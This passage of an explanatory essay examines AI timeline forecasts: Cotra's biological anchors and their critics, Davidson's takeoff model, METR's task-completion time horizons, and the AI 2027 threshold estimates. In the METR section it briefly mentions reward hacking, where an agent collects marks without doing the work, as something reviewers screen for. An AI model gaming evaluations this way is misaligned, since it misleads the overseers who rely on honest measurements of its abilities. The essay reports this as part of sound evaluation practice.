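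She therefore split the range into three hypotheses, each covering three orders of magnitude with a log-uniform distribution. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long horizon from 12 days to 32 years.

### The six anchors and their weights

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
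|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized neural network, feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
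| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | None | None | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because machines already needed far more experience than people, and partly because human products tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. Even then, she found the anchor hard to believe, because if so little computation were enough, companies would be overlooking a technology worth trillions of dollars that they could almost afford.

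For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's computation per second but assumed only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The horizon is between 1 and 32 years, because natural selection acts over the time animals take to live and reproduce. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on this hypothesis a model that learns video games like a person should have cost just over $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build such models with little success, which Cotra took as evidence against the hypothesis.

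The evolution anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra got the second figure by assuming that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. The total excludes the computation needed to simulate the environments in which the animals evolved. Readers discussing *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* debated this omission, and one replied that it hardly matters, because AI would arrive long before anyone could afford a run of that size.

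Cotra set the weights cumulatively. She thought it 90% likely that evolution's computation would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon requirement would be. She gave a combined 35% to the three hypotheses that require the least computation and 30% to the medium horizon, which left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. The last 10% covers the chance that even evolution's total is too little. She kept it small because machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. For example, training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, took less computation than one second of evolution.

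Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra reduced the probability of low thresholds, as the forecaster in the previous section did after four years without a crossing. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP without being transformative, so she set the probability of any threshold below that to zero. She also reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, by less and less towards the top of the range. Nobody had yet tried 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but she reasoned that companies would have paid for such runs if they had expected a transformative model to result. These reductions removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of any other. The evidence above 10²³ FLOP is weaker than a failed attempt would be, because it assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity.

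The final prior is a weighted mixture of the hypotheses' distributions. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of the report, describes another rule for combining two distributions that are separate pieces of evidence about the same number. Under that rule, the combined mean is an average of the two means weighted by precision, and the combined distribution is narrower than either.

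The choice greatly affects the spread. For two bell curves centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, both rules put the mean at 10³⁴·⁵, but the mixture has a standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude and the other rule gives 2.1. The mixture suits Cotra's hypotheses better because they are rival accounts of what training requires, and at most one can be right.

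### From computation to a date

Cotra then estimated when a training run of each size would become affordable. Epoch AI lists three trends behind her estimate:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
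- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between hypotheses.

In a later forecasting tournament, other forecasters gave their own values for several of these inputs, though not for the threshold.

Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI a 10% probability by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). She rounded her median to 2050. She treated the last 10% of her prior as no transformative AI this century.

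A rough calculation with her middle values comes close to that median. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion and, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, to use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the threshold is 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of her prior, effective compute must grow by another 8.4 orders of magnitude. Spending grows 1.4-fold a year, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms each add a factor of 1.3, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. By 2042 it has grown by 6.7 orders of magnitude. By that point spending has reached 1% of American GDP, about $400 billion, and can grow only as fast as the economy. From then on effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year, and the remaining 1.7 orders of magnitude take until about 2049.

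### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as an imaginary dialogue. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains obviously use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

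He said the comparison leaves out knowledge. The computation required for AGI falls as its builders better understand what they are doing. To find the crossing date, a forecaster would need to know how fast this understanding grows and how much computation AGI requires at each level of it, and neither can be learned from biology.

His main example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and that human-level AI would come with them. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not come with them.

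Cotra's model accounts for growing knowledge through the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky tested this rate against history. If the requirement halves every two to three years, algorithms become about fifty times as efficient over 15 years, so researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with fifty times as much computation as it used. He found this absurd, since in 2006 nobody could train networks with more than a few layers.

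Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the criticism but thinks it misses the purpose of the method, which in his reading is to give a soft upper limit on the date of transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that companies almost certainly won't build it by brute-force training on long tasks. But if they could afford even that by 2060, and had four decades to find something cheaper, he would be mildly surprised if they still hadn't succeeded. He puts the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

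Yudkowsky anticipated this defence in his dialogue. The compute-heavy method sets an upper limit only if it would work, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Models have since improved more than he expected, but this isn't a pure test of his claim, because companies have changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

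He also conceded an inconsistency: if the biological estimate is uninformative, he can't use it to show that Cotra's date is too late. He therefore argued separately that the anchors provide very little information about timing and that his own view of AI, for other reasons, implied an earlier date.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quotes Cotra's explanation that her numbers give the probability that enough computation will be affordable, not the probability of transformative AI. She expected them to overstate the probability of transformative AI for a year as close as 2025, because data, testing or regulation might hold a project back, and to understate it for 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. Karnofsky adds that Cotra's report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

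### Why the date now looks too late

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In February 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most current forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score the bio anchors forecast yet, but its inputs can be compared with six years of data. Alexander drew on a comparison by John Crox, who used measurements from Epoch AI.

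According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 is probably a mistake, because Cotra's three rates multiply to about 2.5, and Alexander also gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for growth in physical computation alone. The table shows what each rate implies if it holds steady from 2020 and the threshold is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, the distance Alexander uses.

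| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Change in the date if the threshold moves by 3 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates multiplied) | 30 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 21.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch's data) | 11.7 years | 2.9 years |

The slowest rate gives 2050, close to Cotra's median, and the fastest gives the end of 2031. Growth of 3.6-fold would have given 2042.

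The threshold would have had to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude to move the date as far. At 2.5-fold growth, AI reaches the threshold by the end of 2031 only if the threshold is 4.6 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 instead of twelve. A threshold that low is below even the median of the lifetime anchor. Cotra's readers argued mostly about the anchors, but her growth rates contributed more to the error.

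Alexander attributes Cotra's underestimate of growth mainly to algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch found that they became three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, this explains slightly more than half of the underestimate. The rest came from physical computation, which grew 3.6-fold a year instead of about 1.9-fold, partly because companies trained models for longer, which her model ignored.

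Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but had no transformative model to improve. Later research found that algorithms improve at very different speeds on different tasks, and faster on hard ones than on easy ones such as AlexNet's.

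Her adjustment explains only six years of the delay. With a halving time of 16 months, effective compute would have grown 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and would have increased by the twelve orders of magnitude by 2044 instead of 2050. The other twelve years or so come from the image-recognition trend itself and from her assumption that physical computation would grow slowly.

Alexander quotes a related criticism that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made two years after the report. Hobbhahn said the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the rates of change in prices and algorithms. Cotra's forecast looked suitably uncertain because she gave the threshold a very wide distribution, but nearly all of that uncertainty concerned this one input. By the rule from the previous section, the input with the larger percentage error matters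 more. The true growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude a year, was about 2.6 times the one she used. A distribution of growth rates wide enough to include the true one would have given the years before 2030 much more than the 8% probability she assigned them.

A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten offered a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have settled in advance which date would sound reasonable. In that case, if Cotra had used a higher estimate for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. Alexander answered that she had little freedom to do so, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update had brought the date forward through about five other changes, so the model had plenty of room for adjustment. This doesn't reveal her motives, but the reader is right that the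 model was adjustable, since lengthening the halving time was a judgement call that changed the date by six years.

### What has been tested about the anchors

Alexander is less critical of the anchors than of the growth rates. He considers a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible hypothesis, and says that keeping only this one would hardly change the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He adds that this may have been luck.

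The cancellation is weak support for the method. Averaging cancels errors when several people measure the same thing and err in different directions, but Cotra's anchors are different theories. An estimate dominated by computation in worms' nervous systems doesn't become more relevant because a low estimate offsets it. If the reasoning behind the extreme estimates is unsound, the middle estimate needs separate support.

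Alexander also argues that the short-horizon hypothesis has already failed, because METR's tests show AI completing tasks that take people hours and the world hasn't been transformed. But METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed for each data point in training. Her short-horizon hypothesis allows for a model that trains on quick feedback and then manages much longer tasks, so progress on long tasks is, if anything, what its supporters would expect.

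A fairer test is which thresholds AI has passed without becoming transformative, but so far this has tested very little of the prior. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it would be between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP in Cotra's units at the end of 2026. This is above the lifetime anchor's median, so that hypothesis looks less likely than before, but it had only 5% of the weight. The short-horizon median is still more than an order of magnitude away. At the same growth rate, AI would reach it in about 2028, the medium-horizon median in about 2031 and the long-horizon median in about 2035.

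Even this depends on how one converts today's computation into 2020 FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the efficiency gain from better algorithms, all about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain per year for models from 2023 to 2025. The MIRI figure includes improvements made after the main training run and measures how quickly the computation needed to reach a level of capability already achieved falls.

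If the gain was 16-fold in each of those three years, effective compute is now near 10³² FLOP, and AI has already passed the short-horizon median. If it was 60-fold a year, AI has probably passed the genome median too. This is close to the difficulty Yudkowsky raised, because the anchors specify a threshold for the knowledge of 2020, and forecasters disagree about how far knowledge has advanced since.

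In his weaker reading of biological anchors, Karnofsky treated 2060 as a soft upper limit for transformative AI, and nothing since 2021 makes that date look too early. He also thought it hard to defend a probability above 50% by 2036, but many forecasters now hold such a view.

### Davidson's model and a lower threshold

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in 2023 with a model of how AI progress would accelerate as AI took over more of the work. The model assumed that, with 2022 algorithms, an AI able to automate the whole economy would require 10³⁶ FLOP, and one able to do a fifth of all tasks, weighted by economic value, would require 10³² FLOP. Once AI can do some of the research, algorithms and chips improve faster, and AI's success attracts more investment, so the last part of the progress toward full automation takes less time than a steady trend would suggest. The model put full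 automation at around 2040.

Crox updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), the source of Alexander's comparison, and reached a date of about 2030. Crox raised the growth rates and lowered the threshold by almost four orders of magnitude, but Alexander presents the new date as the effect of using Epoch's growth rates. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's average over several scenarios, some with slower growth, was 2030. Lowering the threshold this far therefore mattered at least as much as raising the growth rates.

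Crox based the new threshold on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated, partly from how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Crox applied this estimate starting from 2.5% and got a threshold of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

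Other starting points give different dates. In Crox's aggressive scenario, the systems of 2024 could already automate 10% of research tasks, the distance from 1% to 100% was 4.5 orders of magnitude, and growth didn't slow. AI could then do all the tasks by the end of 2026. In his conservative scenario, the share was 1%, the distance was eight orders of magnitude and growth slowed sharply, so full automation came in the mid-2030s. Crox admitted that the present share was hard to establish from data and might be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

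## METR's time horizon: measuring where AI stands now

Crox had to guess how much of AI research existing systems could already do. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI's present level instead. The idea came from watching how AI agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that they often struggle to string many actions together even when they have the skill and knowledge for each step. If so, the time a task takes a person should predict whether an AI can do it, and in METR's data it predicts this strongly.

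### From timed people to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The tasks are self-contained and precise enough for a program to mark, and people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, while an engineer who already knew the code would need less time.

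An AI agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the marks without doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. If t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve is

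chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a β of 1, which means that each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour at 15 minutes, 1 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 against at four hours. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% lowers this model's horizon by two doublings, though METR finds very similar trends at both levels.

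The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at 36 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures. In a note on the method's limits, METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Hardly any could be faulty, because no model can score 99% on a test in which 2% of the tasks are broken. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% one, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Improvement on very long tasks flattens the curve, which can lower a model's 80% horizon even if the model has become no worse at short tasks.

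The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. An AI doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon, evidently because length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

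### Seven months or three and a half

In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In January 2026 METR revised the tests, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

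| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row stays the same partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their earlier results in both columns. In the other two rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The start date affects the doubling time more than the change in tasks does. On the January tasks, using all the data gives a doubling time more than twice as long as using only the data from 2024 onward.

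For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two faster figures from January.

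In its original paper, METR projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon is one working week, or 40 hours, in November 2026, reaching a month would take about two more doublings. These would take about seven months at the new rate, until mid-2027, or 14 months at the old rate, until early 2028.

Counting in doublings assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a model that let difficulty rise faster over some ranges of human time than others. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

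On METR's January tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 an hour, so the models released between them were crossing this easy stretch. That may explain some of the fast growth since 2023, but it can't explain all of it, because the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet 3.7, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months.

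### Thirteen months of doubt about the present

The error bars on individual models are wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress, from about four months behind the central estimate to nearly nine months ahead of it.

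The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough failures to fit the curve. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve. A sample that leaves out a few of the hardest tasks gives a much longer horizon. Adding long tasks reduces this problem, which is called saturation. With the 31 long tasks of January 2026, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it had to warn that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

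Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to judge the level, even for someone in the field. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is close to the 40 hours in her first forecast and well below her second, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

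The human times for long tasks are also doubtful. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November tests are estimates too. Random errors have little effect on the trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But a consistent error on long tasks would distort it, because only the recent models' horizons depend on those tasks. If the long tasks took people half as long as METR assumed, the latest models' horizons would halve and the older models' would not change. Over two years of growth, that would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 100.

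ErnestScribbler found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but when someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six. Including the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. He couldn't test whether METR's stronger engineers had worked on the harder tasks. If they did, METR underestimates how long the long tasks take, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimates.

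Including the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon widens Lifland's 80% interval only from 13.8 doublings to 14.0, because his threshold prior is already so wide. The uncertainty matters more to a forecaster who thinks she knows the threshold to within a few doublings, because 13 months may be a large part of the remaining wait.

### Whether the threshold is on this yardstick

Horizons on other kinds of work can differ systematically from those on METR's tasks, by much more than the statistical error. In its note on limits, METR reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, or roughly a year and a half to two years at the November rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do software tasks of about two hours, but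 its horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Even within programming, length doesn't always predict success. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with the success rate. METR's researcher did not know why.

METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it studied. If that continues, AI will reach any given task length later in the fields where it is behind, but the delay will be predictable. Work that depends on judgement is harder to forecast this way because METR has no time horizon for it. Models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had graded every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations,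 and that it now grades Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These grades have no doubling time, so a forecaster can't extrapolate them as she would a time horizon.

Slow feedback is one likely reason for the weakness. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Cotra allowed for training horizons of months or years to account for the same difficulty.

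Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools. But it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

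Automating AI research may require good judgement about which experiments to run as well as the ability to complete long stretches of checkable work. If so, the milestone arrives only once AI has both, and the time horizon can be used to forecast only the second. If the horizon passes the level a forecaster expected to be sufficient and the milestone hasn't arrived, the required tasks may be longer than she thought, or AI may still lack the necessary judgement.

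Time horizons may also be less informative for very long tasks, because these can often be divided. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but can divide a month-long project fairly well. Work that takes one person several years is nearly always a collection of smaller jobs. If long projects could always be fully divided, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others, and longer horizons would add little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. Years of one person's work might then count as a few months, which would leave fewer doublings between today's AI and the threshold.

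### An index of many benchmarks

Some forecasters use a broader measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Statisticians can build such a scale with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that Fithian also applied to METR's tasks. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a model's score from the gap between the two. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a harder one show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. With a chain of such overlaps, researchers can compare an old model that fails every hard test with a new one that passes every easy test.

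The index's predictions depend only on the gaps between capability and difficulty. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change them, and neither does doubling the unit, as long as the curves stretch with it. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, and no score on the index means "can replace a company's programmers". To place a milestone on the index, a forecaster first has to tie the index to something else. With a time horizon, she can at least picture ten years of engineering work and ask whether an AI that could do it would be enough to reach the milestone.

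Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to both benchmarks and indices. Claiming that AI is improving at a steady rate requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in capability, and a large rise may reflect a small one.

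The choice of scale matters less for a crossing date than for a claim about speed. Changing the scale moves the trend and the threshold together, so they still meet on the same day. But the choice can change the forecast date if the forecaster extends the trend as a straight line, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another. In Fithian's result, for example, steady growth in the logarithm of task length is not steady growth in difficulty.

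The usual way to interpret the index is to convert it into time horizons, using models that have both an index score and a time horizon. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, checks such conversions against real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). One conversion gave the best AI of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated 80% horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about the tasks their employees give to AI. Faisal puts his results at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. For the same models, the horizons converted from the index were 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. Those gaps are a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at METR's latest rate.

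Part of the gap may come from requiring 80% success on real requests, some of which nobody could fulfil. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like Claude Sonnet 3.7's, that would make its horizon look a quarter of its true length. That would account for two of the five doublings and leave an eight- to tenfold gap.

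A separate test that doesn't depend on any conversion also found a shortfall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for employees.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record for estimating a growth rate. If the difference lasts, a forecaster who relies on METR's tests will overestimate the present level and underestimate the doubling time for the work she cares about, and both errors will make her forecast date too early.

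## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: guessing the task length required

METR uses tests to estimate the length of the tasks today's AI can complete. A forecaster still has to guess how long the tasks it can complete must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability distribution for that length in the forecast they wrote for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027.

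The AI Futures Project had no natural "human level" of task length to aim for in its forecast. Its blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that human skill doesn't run out at a certain task length as AI's does. A poor programmer can't write programs of any length, while a good one can write both short and long programs, because people break a large project into smaller goals and change the plan as they go. A forecaster could extend AI's trend to tasks of 80 years, a human lifespan, or to infinity, but the group thought neither choice was principled.

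METR had used one working month, for two reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month would also be able to write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a person does.

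### Ten years or six weeks

Lifland first estimated that the required horizon was six months for real work. He thought an AI that could do six-month jobs fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon of less than a week was very unlikely to be enough. His 80% interval for real jobs ran from one week to 12 years. He then converted these figures to METR's scale, which gave a median of ten years and an interval of one month to 1,200 years.

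Lifland had several reasons for raising the median twentyfold. Real work often gives little feedback on whether it is going well, and he guessed this was the most important difference from METR's tasks. The people METR timed were competent, but they weren't the best available, weren't always experts in the task and were new to the code. On problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Slow human times inflate an AI's measured horizon, so the required horizon has to be higher too. But Lifland expected familiarity to matter less on long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn. He also noted that METR marks some tasks more harshly than an employer would.

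The upper limit of 1,200 years has the same origin. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland was allowing for the possibility that METR's tasks are such a poor guide to real work that an AI would need a 1,200-year horizon on them to do a few months of real work.

If his doubts about real work and about the conversion are independent, the conversion accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in his threshold prior. His interval for real work covers a factor of 600, or 9.2 doublings, and his interval on METR's scale covers 13.8 doublings. With independence, the squares of the interval widths add, so the conversion alone has an interval of about 10.3 doublings. Researchers could reduce this part of the uncertainty by comparing results on METR's tests with real work.

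Jurkovic, who was working at METR, noted that the people in METR's data had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once it reached the same horizon. He took ten years as a sensible upper bound, and thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. His interval ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or two working years.

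The 90-minute figure is weak evidence for a low threshold. The AI Futures Project attributes it to people's unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, adds that METR's payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early. Jurkovic's point about one-month horizons fits a weaker milestone than the one he was forecasting, because a superhuman coder must be able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does.

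Ho's main argument favours a higher threshold. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet AI with a one-hour horizon had not taken over email. A useful reply often depends on earlier conversations and the sender's preferences. An AI usually doesn't know these, and METR's self-contained tasks don't require them. Ho also uses chess to show how misleading a single field can be. A rough analysis by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu suggests that the same method applied to chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

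A stricter reliability standard could also raise the required task length. Lifland used 80% reliability, partly because METR reports it and partly because he expected a superhuman coder to have fewer odd weaknesses than current AI. Ho notes that real tasks often need 95% or more. On METR's curve for Claude Sonnet 3.7, raising reliability from 80% to 95% divides the horizon by nearly five. Requiring 95% would therefore add a little over two doublings, or about ten months at Lifland's rate.

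### How the curve can matter more than the threshold

Lifland's prior over the threshold is extremely wide, but his date depends even more on how he expects the trend to continue. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes τ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T = τ(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

Growth is exponential when d is 1, which makes T equal to nτ, and superexponential when d is below 1. Lifland gave a 45% probability to d being 1, 45% to 0.9 and 10% to 1.1. The table uses a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and a working year of 2,000 hours. It shows how many months AI takes to reach four thresholds: Jurkovic's median of 1.5 months, and the bottom, middle and top of Lifland's interval.

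| Each doubling takes | 1 month (9.4 doublings) | 1.5 months (10.0 doublings) | 10 years (16.3 doublings) | 1,200 years (23.2 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 65 | 71 | 168 | 365 |
| The same time as the last | 42 | 45 | 73 | 104 |
| 10% less time than the last | 28 | 29 | 37 | 41 |

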